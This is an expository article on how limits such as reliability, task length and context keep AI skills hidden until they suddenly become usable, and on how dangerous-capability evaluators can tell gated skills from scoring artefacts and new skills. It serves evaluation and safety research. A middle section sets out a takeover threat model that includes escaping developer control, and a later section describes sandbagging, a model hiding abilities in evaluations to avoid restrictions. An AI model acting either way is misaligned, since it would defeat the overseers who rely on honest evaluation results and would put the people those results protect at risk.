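# Gating variables in AI capability: how limits on reliability, task length and context hide skills until they become usable

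## What it means for a skill to be gated

A gated skill is something an AI system can do but that nobody can use yet, because another property of the system falls short. The system may make mistakes too often, lose track of long tasks, or take in too little material at once. Once that property improves enough, the skill can become usable within one or two releases, even though the skill itself has grown no faster than before. This matters most to people who test AI systems for dangerous abilities, since a system may fail their tests because of a shortfall that the next release removes.

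Gating is easiest to see in software. A language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text) can often write a correct function, a short piece of code that does one job. A whole project is harder because dozens of functions have to work together, and the project has to install without errors and meet every requirement. The model needs a scaffold to attempt a project. A scaffold is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns. A model in a scaffold is called an agent, and researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring rule.

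For a while, agents did badly on whole software projects. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), agents start with a requirements document and an empty workspace. The strongest passed under 40% of the tests on average and rarely reproduced a complete project. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., May 2026) tested nine models on rebuilding 200 existing programs, and no model fully rebuilt any of them. Five months later, *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi et al., 2026) gave 13 models 186 projects to build from a written specification, and the best model finished 67.7%.

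The three results come from different benchmarks, so they do not form a trend. Unfair tests can push scores on whole projects towards zero whatever the model's ability, and Ding and colleagues put much effort into removing them. Their table allows a better comparison because the models worked on the same tasks in the same scaffold. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished 22.6% of projects, Opus 4.8 finished 51.9% and Opus 5 finished 67.7%, though Opus 4.6 ran at a lower effort setting than the other two.

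In *Zero2Repo*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 17 projects and gave credit only when every hidden test passed. Of the 121 failures that were fully graded, 95 passed at least 90% of the tests, so the agents had written most of a working project but received no credit. Another 51 runs were never fully graded, some because they ran out of time or never submitted anything.

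### Skill, gating variable and usable capability

A skill is what a model can do on part of a task when someone supplies everything else the task needs. Usable capability is what the model can do from start to finish, under the conditions in which someone would use it. A gating variable is a property, such as reliability, task length or usable context (the amount of material a model can work with at once), that must reach some level before anyone can use the skill.

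Whether a limit gates a skill depends on the task. If a model loses track of its work after an hour, that limit doesn't affect a ten-minute job but rules out a week-long one.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could cause, or help cause, a specified serious harm, such as a break-in to a critical computer system. Evaluators usually report the result as a headline score, a single number such as average accuracy. If the headline score on a long task is low, the model may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but fail at something else the task requires. Evaluators should expect very different things from the next model in these two cases.

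### Five generations of a model

A toy model makes the difference concrete. Let *s* be the skill, here the chance that a model does the hard part of a task correctly once everything else is in place. Let *g* be the chance that the model gets everything else in place, that is, the chance of passing the gate. Usable capability *U* is then

*U* = *s* × *g*.

The numbers below are invented. The last column holds the plain average of *s* and *g*, for comparison.

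| Generation | Skill *s* | Chance of passing the gate *g* | Usable capability *U* | Average of *s* and *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Skill makes its largest gains between generations 1 and 3, more than doubling, while usable capability barely changes. An evaluator who ran 50 independent start-to-finish attempts would have an 86% chance of seeing no successes on generation 1 and a 61% chance on generation 2. On generation 3, the evaluator would expect one or two successes. Then, in a single generation, skill rises by 0.15 and usable capability rises twelvefold.

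The size of the rise depends on how much skill had built up while the gate was shut. From generation 3 to generation 5, usable capability rises by 0.775. Skill that already existed at generation 3 accounts for 0.595 of that (0.70 times the 0.85 by which the gate moved), and skill gained afterwards accounts for the remaining 0.18. If skill had stayed at 0.30 from the start, the same gate opening would have raised usable capability to only 0.27.

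When the gate opens also affects how usable capability grows. If it had opened fully at generation 2, usable capability would have been 0.003, 0.45, 0.63, 0.77 and 0.81 in successive generations. The final level is the same, but observers get three more generations between the first serious result and the last one.

Multiplying *s* by *g* gives the exact usable capability only if the model does the hard part equally well in runs where it passes the gate by itself and in runs where an evaluator helps it through. If a model mostly passes the gate on easy tasks, where it would also do the hard part well, usable capability will be higher than *s* × *g*. Real values of *g* are also hard to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes systematic evaluations of agents' reliability as limited and lacking standardisation.

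### Why the parts multiply, and when they average

Economists worked out this arithmetic for factories. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took his title from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because the launch temperature made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. In his model a product takes *n* tasks. Each worker has a quality *q*, the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, when that worker does the task. A *q* of 0.95 could describe a worker who does the job perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise ruins the product, or one who always leaves the product at 95% of its value. For a fixed number of tasks and a given amount of capital, expected output is proportional to

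*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ.

Ten workers, each with a quality of 0.95, therefore deliver about 60% of the full value. Nine perfect workers and one with a quality of 0.10 deliver 10%, although their average quality is 0.91.

The product form assumes that different workers' mistakes are independent and that extra quantity cannot make up for poor quality. In one of Kremer's examples, two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one. These assumptions lead to the property that matters most for gating, which is that improving one task is worth more when all the other tasks go better. Economists call this a positive cross derivative. In the toy model, raising *g* by 0.10 would add 0.03 to usable capability at generation 1 and 0.085 at generation 4.

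The same arithmetic suggests why scores on whole projects can change so fast. The median project in the benchmark by Ding and colleagues has 38 hidden tests. A model that passed each test independently with probability 0.95 would complete 14% of such projects, and at 0.99 it would complete 68%. Real failures cluster, so these figures can't be used to estimate any model's pass rate per test. Still, the gap between them is close to the gap between the weakest and strongest of the 13 models (11.7% and 67.7%). Researchers still dispute whether such jumps are real or come from the scoring.

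Averaging is the right choice when one strength can replace another. Kremer discusses the extreme case of two pilots, one of whom is a backup. If each pilot independently has a 70% chance of landing the plane, the chance that at least one succeeds is 91%, compared with 49% if the landing needed both.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy in which machines and people can replace each other freely within a task. Between tasks, the model sets the elasticity of substitution (how easily more of one input replaces another) below one, so even unlimited output of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another.

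AI agents can also use their strengths to compensate for some weaknesses. An agent that cannot keep a long specification in context may be able to save it to a file and reread the relevant page, so its skill with tools makes up for its weak memory. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) calls such workarounds "capability contortions". Where a good workaround exists, the weak property no longer limits performance on that task much, and an evaluator who multiplies scores for the separate properties will underestimate the model.

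Overall indices of AI ability tend to average scores across different areas. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated one such index for OpenAI's GPT-5 from its scores in ten areas. The ordinary average gives 58%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, gives 16%, and the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more, gives 0. In a simulation, Fourati raised GPT-5's score for storing long-term memories from 0 to 30% without changing the other scores, and the combined measure rose substantially.

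The direction of this result is more trustworthy than the 16%. A single zero would make the whole product zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the size of that number affects the answer. It is also doubtful that a general index should multiply scores at all, since many tasks need no long-term memory. Multiplying has to be justified by what a particular task requires.

Averages also cause problems in research on work and automation. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) argue that when the qualities of tasks multiply, decisions to automate come in discrete jumps even as machines improve smoothly, and that indices that average over tasks overstate how many workers AI will displace. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) model production as a sequence of steps and find that the gains depend on how the steps suited to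 AI cluster in the workflow, as well as how many there are. An unsuitable step splits a long automated run in two if it falls in the middle, but not if it falls at the end.

### The last missing ability

The toy model has one skill and one gate, but the harms that worry evaluators usually require several abilities together. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) observe that planning a biological attack or carrying out a cyber exploit takes a combination of reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge. They also think a model probably needs some minimum of memory or planning ability before even very strong mathematical ability has much effect on the world.

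An argument in AI safety discussions builds on this. It responds to people who doubt that an AI system could become dangerous with little warning, given how gradual progress has been. Its steps are these:

1. A catastrophe such as an AI takeover would require a combination of abilities, for example escaping the developer's control, designing a virus, persuading people and doing AI research.
2. Each ability improves gradually, but its practical value arrives over a short stretch, as it did for coding agents in late 2025.
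3. The abilities do not wait for one another. While one lags, the rest keep improving.
4. Without the lagging ability the combination does not work, so the improvement in the others does no visible harm.
5. When the lagging ability finally arrives, the others are therefore already advanced, and the longer the delay, the more advanced they are.

Chess ratings show how gradual improvement can suddenly become useful. Under the standard formula, a player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to score about 9%, an equal player 50%, and a player rated 400 points above about 91%. A program that gains rating points at a constant pace will lose nearly every game against a given opponent for years, and then, over a much shorter period, start winning nearly every game.

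Proponents of the argument also raise caveats. The abilities may arrive at different times or in different models, which would let researchers study each one before the combination exists. But there are probably dangerous abilities that nobody is tracking. All the abilities may depend on general intelligence closely enough to arrive at nearly the same time, in which case few would accumulate while waiting for a missing one. Skill at AI research is a special case, because a system that has it could repair its own weaknesses in other areas. And it is unclear how anyone would respond to a warning that models had become, for instance, superhumanly persuasive.

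The weakest premise is probably that the other abilities keep improving while a skill is gated. Some will, such as chemistry and coding, because they have other commercial uses. But some skills may need practice on complete tasks. An agent that never reaches the last third of a long project gets little training in what goes wrong there, so it may have less hidden skill than tests of the separate parts suggest.

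A skill may also have more than one gate. If the task in the toy model had a second requirement that the model met only 10% of the time, usable capability at generation 5 would be 0.08, even with the first gate wide open.

Mollick (2025) gives an everyday example of a gated skill becoming usable in *The Shape of AI*. Models had been able to read and summarise source material for over a year, but they had to build slides by writing code, and the results were dull. When Google brought out a much better image generator, its NotebookLM could draw each slide as a picture, and the older skill in summarising became useful for presentations.

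Mollick borrows the term "reverse salient" from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electrical systems, who used it for the one problem that holds back a whole system. AI companies concentrate on such problems once they notice them, which is a reason to expect some gates to open faster than past progress suggests. Mollick also expects each advance to leave other tasks that still need people, which fits the idea that there is often another gate behind the first.

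### Other reasons a skill goes unused

A gated skill is easy to confuse with several other cases where a model appears weaker than it is, and an evaluator should respond to each differently.

Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training. A model is under-elicited when the evaluator has not achieved this. In tests by Yang, Shi and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 15 of 17 projects in one scaffold and 12 in another, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 14 and 11. Each figure comes from a single run per project, so chance may explain part of the difference, but a tester who tried only the worse scaffold would have reported a weaker model.

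Ding and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 completed more projects with more reasoning effort, but Opus 4.8's gains stopped at the second-highest setting. This plateau is modest evidence that its remaining failures reflect a limit of the model and its scaffold, at least as far as reasoning effort is concerned.

A commenter on the forum post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* proposes a rough upper bound on the capabilities that testers are missing. It assumes that, with better elicitation, models could do as well on messier real-world tasks as they do on the kinds of task that developers train them on with rewards for success. This assumption is cautious, which is useful in safety work, but it treats gated skills as if they were only poorly elicited. A messy task may be longer than the training tasks or involve more material, and better prompting will not fix a shortfall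 caused by limits on task length or context.

Capability overhang is a looser term. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI systems can do now and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. On this definition, the model can already do the work from start to finish but adoption lags, whereas when a skill is gated, users cannot get the finished result however hard they try.

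A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) separates two forms: hiding an ability in a dangerous-capability evaluation to avoid restrictions on deployment, and holding back effort on safety work such as security review. A sandbagging model's low score is wrong because the model could already do the harmful task. When a skill is gated, the model cannot yet finish the task, so the low score is correct, but it would be a mistake to expect the same score from the model's successor.

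Finally, the obstacle may lie outside the model. Mollick cites a study in which GPT-4.1, with suitable prompts and support, reproduced and updated 12 medical evidence reviews in two days, work that would conventionally take about 12 work-years. The model could not open supplementary files or email study authors for unpublished data. These gaps caused under 1% of the errors, and the process still needed a person. The remedy was access to files and email, which a better scaffold might provide without any change to the model.

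Physical obstacles are harder to remove. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an August 2026 guide to AI testing from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports a study of non-experts who tried to write a protocol for recovering a virus. Those with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with those who had only the internet. A separate laboratory trial with 153 participants tested whether people could complete the multistage work, and found no significant effect of AI. That trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones, but it does measure help with laboratory work separately from help with the written plan.

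### The gate in CSIS's ladders

CSIS uses the word "gate" differently, to mean the threshold beyond which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor, such as a lone novice, a criminal group or a state. The actor climbs towards the gate on a ladder whose rungs are expertise, money, materials, equipment and access. Every actor starts with some rungs, and AI can add others. The gate's height represents how hard the harm is to bring about, regardless of its severity.

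CSIS's gate applies to an actor and a harm, while a gating variable applies to a model and a task. Gating variables affect whether an actor reaches CSIS's gate by limiting which rungs a model can dependably add. Suppose an attacker can handle two steps of a five-step intrusion, and a model has the skill for the other three but loses track of the operation before completing them. The model adds no dependable rungs. If the next release can stay on track for long enough, it adds all three at once, and the attacker may reach CSIS's gate even though the model has learned nothing new about breaking into computers. A model may also be free of every gating variable while the harm stays out of reach, because the actor has no laboratory or no enriched uranium.

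Evaluators can express how close a model is to making a harmful task feasible as a margin, the distance between a gating variable's present value and the value at which the task becomes feasible. The margin depends on who is using the model. A skilled team can check the model's work, restart it when it strays from the task and do the steps it cannot do, so the team can use skills that a novice with the same model cannot. A margin measured for unassisted novices will therefore overstate the margin for experts.

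## Whether a sudden jump is real or comes from the scoring

A headline score can jump from one model to the next for three reasons. The jump may be a scoring artefact, meaning that the model improved steadily but the scoring rule made the improvement look sudden. A gated skill may have become usable, or the new model may have learned a skill that the old one lacked. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about how common each reason is.

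### Abilities that appeared only in large models

The dispute started with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and gathered dozens of examples. On arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero below 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and did far better from that size up. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at 68 billion. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would have expected the larger models to fail too.

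It is easy to misread why a model fails. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of word meanings, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the major redesign that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring explained part of the pattern. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language-model tests, small models assigned steadily higher probability to the right answers as the models got larger, even while their scores stayed near chance. But Wei and colleagues thought this explanation was incomplete because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers that could be partly wrong.

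### A worked sum

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attribute sudden jumps much more to scoring. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules. Exact string match gives a point only if the whole answer is right. Multiple-choice grade gives a point only if the model assigns the right option the highest probability, so a tiny shift in probability can change the score from zero to one.

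Exact match gives no partial credit. The answer to 4,728 + 6,815 is 11,543. A model that answers 11,553 gets four of the five digits right but scores zero, the same as a model that answers with a random word. If five successive models get each digit right 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the time, and errors in different digits are independent, each model's chance of a fully correct answer is its per-digit accuracy raised to the fifth power.

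| Per-digit accuracy | Wrong digits per answer, on average | Exact match | Chance that a 100-sum test records no correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.03% | 97% |
| 40% | 3 | 1% | 36% |
| 60% | 2 | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 1 | 33% | under 0.1% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 0% |

Each model gets one fewer digit wrong per answer than the model before it, yet the exact-match score barely rises at first and then rises by 67 points in the last step. Most tests are small, which makes the effect worse, because an evaluator would need about 3,100 sums to expect a single correct answer from the weakest model.

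Schaeffer and colleagues checked this reasoning on four sizes of GPT-3. When they rescored the same answers by counting the edits needed to correct them, the jumps turned into smooth improvement. When they kept exact match but added more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to gain an ability suddenly by giving credit only when a network got several images in a row right.

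The 92% figure is limited evidence because it counts the scoring rules under which people reported jumps, and some of those jumps might still appear under a less strict one. The paper warns against concluding that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### When the harsh rule is the right one

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepted the arithmetic but objected to the word "mirage". In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, published on Windows on Theory, he compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height grows steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. If the athlete has to clear a real hurdle, that chance matters more than the jump height.

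Barak argues that many real tasks are like this, especially those that involve reasoning, because they take a series of steps and one wrong step can make the later ones wrong too. Often nobody knows how to divide such a task into predictable parts until someone has solved it. So a developer may predict a model's average error precisely and still not know which new tasks the model will be able to do.

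The same arithmetic produces both scoring artefacts and gated skills, but evaluators can separate them by checking whether partial success has any value to the person using the model. A translation with one clumsy word is still useful, so a test that fails it for that word will produce artefacts. A program that has to run, or an intrusion that has to reach its target, is often worth nothing until the last part works. For these tasks, exact match measures usable capability and partial credit measures the skill building up before it becomes usable, so an evaluator needs both numbers.

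### Measuring very rare successes

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock Predictable Scaling from Emergent Abilities*, kept the strict scoring rule but measured success rates under it far more finely. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt a question until it succeeds, up to about 100,000 times. The success rate is the number of successes divided by the average number of attempts, and the method can measure rates as low as one in 100,000.

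Allowing many attempts at each problem revealed ability that ordinary tests missed. Pythia-410M, a small open model, solved none of 41 puzzles that asked it to name a film from emoji when it had one attempt at each. It solved 2 with 100 attempts per puzzle and 31 with 10,000.

Researchers can also use these small numbers to make forecasts. Using models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues predicted that a 2.4-billion-parameter model would solve 5.99% of the problems in a coding test, and it did. Their forecast for the emoji puzzles was less accurate. They predicted 0.31%, and the actual result was 0.26%.

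They then tested the idea that emergent abilities come from tasks with many steps. Their starting point is a formula for how the success rate *P* grows with the number of parameters *N*:

*P* = exp(−*c* *N*^−α), where *c* and α are positive constants for the task.

The quantity −ln *P*, which can be called the shortfall, is zero when the model always succeeds and grows as success becomes rarer. Under the formula, each tenfold increase in model size divides the shortfall by the same number. The tasks that Hu and colleagues forecast followed this pattern. On four other tasks, which required models to pick up unusual patterns from a few examples, the shortfall fell by larger and larger factors as models grew. Hu and colleagues call only this kind of acceleration "emergent".

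Multiplying success rates means adding shortfalls, and their sum behaves in the opposite way. In a hypothetical two-step task, each tenfold increase in model size cuts step A's shortfall to a tenth of its previous value and step B's to half.

| Relative model size | Shortfall of step A | Shortfall of step B | Total shortfall | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 | 17% |
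| 100 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 77% |

The total shortfall shrinks by a factor of 5.6, then 3.1, then 2.2. Progress slows because the step that improves quickly is soon nearly perfect, and further gains then depend almost entirely on the slow one. Hu and colleagues proved that this holds for any number of steps if each step follows the formula. They therefore rejected multi-step reasoning as a general explanation of emergence.

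Their proof doesn't rule out gating, however. In the invented example, the success rate still goes from almost nothing to 17% in one step, which any evaluator would call a jump. The proof shows only that multiplying ordinary steps cannot produce the extra acceleration seen on the four unusual tasks. It is also limited to changes in model size, and a gate can open because a developer lengthens the context window or builds a better scaffold.

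Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a model contains competing internal mechanisms for the same task, and that performance accelerates when a faster-improving mechanism overtakes the others. They call their own check of this idea superficial.

### Thresholds that gentler scoring does not remove

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that some jumps remain even with a continuous score, so scoring does not cause all of them. They trained more than 30 models of different sizes and tracked pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. On eight of 12 tests, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, models stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, regardless of their size.

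For the two exam tests, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with continuous scores and found the same threshold. One was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to each option. Before the threshold, it improved but got no better than 0.75, the score for giving all four options equal probability. A score can therefore improve smoothly because a model is getting closer to random guessing, which is not progress on the exam. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to models trained on the same text, split into tokens the same way, so evaluators can't use it for other models.

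Chance also affects when a skill appears. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random numbers used in training. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could add numbers longer than any in their training and a group that could not. The two groups were still distinct when error was measured on a continuous scale. The probability of success rose gradually with model size. Because developers rarely repeat a large training run, a jump between two releases may partly reflect luck.

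In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues reset part of a small language model 80 times and retrained each copy on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of copies scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Failure to learn the answer format can therefore hide whatever knowledge a model has.

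*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines copies of small models saved throughout training. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed tiny, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. At the same time, the models developed new attention patterns, which determine which earlier words a model uses to predict the next one. Transferring up to 16 of these patterns into the earlier copy produced most of the improvement.

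That result is hard to classify as either a gated skill or a new one, because the earlier version had nearly everything it needed. Evaluators should count it as a new skill, because no prompt, tool or extra time is known to supply an attention pattern. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published in November, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still unclear which of the others reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

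### New skills or more dependable old ones

The more recent version of the dispute concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for correct results. A common test uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If training only makes a model more dependable, the original model should catch up once both have enough attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that the trained models' solutions were already among those the original models could produce, which supports the view that training only makes them more dependable.

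In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) examined 20 trained models on physics and mathematics and divided each gain into finishing, reliability and reach. Finishing means answering before the token budget (the limit on how much text a model can produce) runs out, and reliability means being right once finished. Reach is the number of problems that the original model finished but got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the number where the reverse happened.

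When token budgets were tight, finishing accounted for 82% of the changes. On one group of problems where training had helped at a budget of about 4,000 tokens, the original models scored 44% and the trained ones 68%. With about 64,000 tokens, the original models scored 80%, so they already had the skill but needed a larger budget to show it. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any set of problems. These were open models of up to 32 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may differ.

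Other experiments did find new abilities. In *KARL* (2026), an agent trained to search for information did better with two attempts than the original model did with 16. That is suggestive, but 16 attempts is a small sample, since a model that succeeds on 17% of attempts will still fail 16 times in a row about 5% of the time.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave an agent 64 attempts at each question and varied how many rounds of searching each attempt allowed. Some questions need one search to find out what to search for next, so an agent limited to one search per attempt can't reliably answer them, however many attempts it gets. On 100 such questions, the trained agent solved five that it had failed before training and failed one that it had solved. If each of these six changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split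 at least this uneven would happen 22% of the time, so the result is weak evidence for the new capability that the paper claims.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a clearer case, using a family of coding problems that the original model never solved. At first, rewarding only complete solutions could not help because the model produced none. Training therefore began by giving credit for each test passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. After a period of exploration, the success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

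The two views may describe different starting points. In small-scale experiments, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found that training reinforced old habits when a model had seen too few successes, but taught it a new, general behaviour once the number passed a threshold. If this holds for larger models, a rare success in an old model deserves attention even if it was too rare to be useful, because further training might build on it.

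### The missing scale

An evaluator needs a scale on which equal distances mean equal amounts of capability to call a change a jump, and no such scale exists for AI. Scores can usually be used to rank models, but not to show that one improvement was twice as large as another. Similarly, a pupil who gets six questions right is not 50% better at mathematics than one who gets four.

How large a jump in time horizon looks depends on the scale used. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that it is predicted to complete at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. That increase of 426 minutes is larger than the gain from all the progress in computing that led to Opus 4.5. It is also only about 1.3 doublings, a modest step in a long series.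 Neither scale is obviously the right one.

Combining many benchmarks does not solve this. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely used example, assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, only shifted or stretched. Benchmarks introduced since the start of 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many test the kinds of reasoning that developers were then training for. The apparent acceleration of AI in 2024 could therefore come partly from the tests. A developer that waits a year between models will also seem to make bigger jumps than one that releases every month.

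An evaluator can still classify a change on one specified task. Both a success rate and the finding that an old model succeeds once someone supplies a missing file have a clear meaning there. Claims about a "huge leap" in general capability should carry little weight in a safety decision unless someone can restate them as changes on specified tasks.

### Tests that separate the explanations

The table shows the results to expect under each explanation when an evaluator compares an old model with a new one. In an assisted run, the evaluator supplies the step or resource they suspect is blocking the model.

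| Test | Scoring artefact | Gated skill | Newly learned skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether partial success is useful in practice | It is | It has little or no value | Either answer is possible |
| Rescore saved answers with partial credit | The jump mostly disappears | The old model was already good at the crucial part | The jump remains in the crucial part |
| Sample the old model heavily on the whole task | Successes occur about as often as its accuracy on the parts predicts | Rare successes if reliability is the gate, perhaps none if the gate is a fixed limit | No successes beyond lucky guesses |
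| Give the old model an assisted run | There is no blocking step to supply | It comes close to the new model | It still fails at the crucial part |
| Measure how probable the old model finds the new model's solutions | Fairly probable | The crucial part is fairly probable | The crucial part is very improbable |

If someone has kept the models' answers, rescoring them takes the least effort of any test and should come first. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends separating questions by difficulty, varying the prompts and removing worked examples from them before claiming emergence.

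In heavy sampling, the number of attempts needs to fit the threat. If an attacker can easily retry 10,000 times and recognise a success, a success rate of one in 1,000 is already usable. The method is unsuitable for multiple-choice questions, because a model that keeps guessing will eventually be right. It can also miss a gated skill completely. A model that cannot fit a document into its context may fail on every attempt, even if it could have used the document well. In that case, only an assisted run will reveal the skill.

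The probability test comes from work such as *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which a newly trained model solved three competition problems that earlier versions had not. The earlier versions assigned very low probability to the new model's 15 correct solutions, which suggests a new skill. An old model may also assign low probability to a solution just because the new model writes differently, so evaluators should reword the solution in the old model's style before measuring its probability.

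Many jumps will have more than one cause, and an evaluator can divide the gain among them, as with the toy model's five generations. Suppose an old model finishes 40% of its attempts and is right in 70% of those, while a new one finishes 90% and is right in 80%. Overall success rises from 28% to 72%, a gain of 44 points. Finishing more often accounts for 35 of those points if calculated at the old accuracy, or 40 at the new accuracy, and better accuracy accounts for the remaining 9 or 4. The gate explains most of the rise either way, but reporting both figures avoids making the split look more exact than it is.

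## Finding the blocking step and measuring the skill behind it

By the time a comparison of two models shows that a gate has opened, the skill behind it is already usable. To get any warning, an evaluator has to find the gate while the model still fails the task. The procedure has five steps:

1. Name the harmful outcome and the actor who would bring it about.
2. Divide the task into the stages that the actor would have to complete.
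3. Score the model on each stage alone, starting from a point at which the earlier stages are complete.
4. Run the whole task from start to finish without help.
5. Run it again, but supply the stage that appears to be blocking the model.

Scoring the stages measures skill, and the unaided run measures usable capability. The assisted run at the end tests whether the suspected stage accounts for the gap between them.

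### A five-stage example

Suppose a model succeeds at the five stages of a task 90%, 90%, 5%, 90% and 90% of the time. Its average stage score of 73% looks respectable. But if the model has to pass every stage, and success at one stage doesn't affect its chances at another, it completes the whole task only 3.3% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9).

| Condition | Average of the model's own stage scores | Success on the whole task |
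|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.73 | 3.3% |
| Evaluator supplies stage 1 | 0.73 | 3.6% |
| Evaluator supplies stage 3 | 0.73 | 66% |
| No help, but the model's own rate at stage 3 rises to 0.5 | 0.82 | 33% |

With stage 3 supplied, the model completes the rest of the task 66% of the time. Supplying stage 1 changes almost nothing, because the model could already do that stage nearly every time. The last row shows a possible next release that improves only at stage 3. Its average score rises by nine points, while its success on the whole task rises tenfold.

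Testing with assistance also takes fewer runs. In 30 unaided runs, the evaluator has a 37% chance of seeing no successes. The evaluator then couldn't tell this model from one that lacks every skill the task needs. In 30 runs with stage 3 supplied, the evaluator should see about 20 successes.

A poor result in an assisted run is harder to interpret. If the model also succeeded only 5% of the time at stage 4, supplying stage 3 would raise its success on the whole task from 0.2% to just 3.6%. Supplying both stages would raise it to 73%. An evaluator who stopped after the first assisted run would miss most of the model's skill.

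### Choosing the actor and the stages

The first step is to identify the actor, because people differ in what they can already do. CSIS advises evaluators to state what the actor already has, which bottleneck the model weakens, and what human work and physical constraints remain. In the five-stage example, a criminal group that can reliably do stage 3 itself would succeed 66% of the time with the model's help, while a novice who depends on the model for all five stages would succeed 3.3% of the time.

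Past incidents are a good guide to the stages. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) analysed over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven representative types of attack, such as phishing. They used a standard division of an attack into seven stages, starting with researching the target (reconnaissance) and preparing the tools (weaponisation), and ending with the attacker's final goal, such as stealing data.

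To find the stages that hold attackers back, the team asked ten security experts at Google what it would cost to repeat 13 major past attacks without AI. They defined a bottleneck as any stage that accounted for at least 10% of the total cost. Weaponisation was a bottleneck in nine of the attacks and accounted for 36% of the cost on average, while reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and accounted for 19%. These figures are rough because only one or two experts made the initial estimates for each attack.

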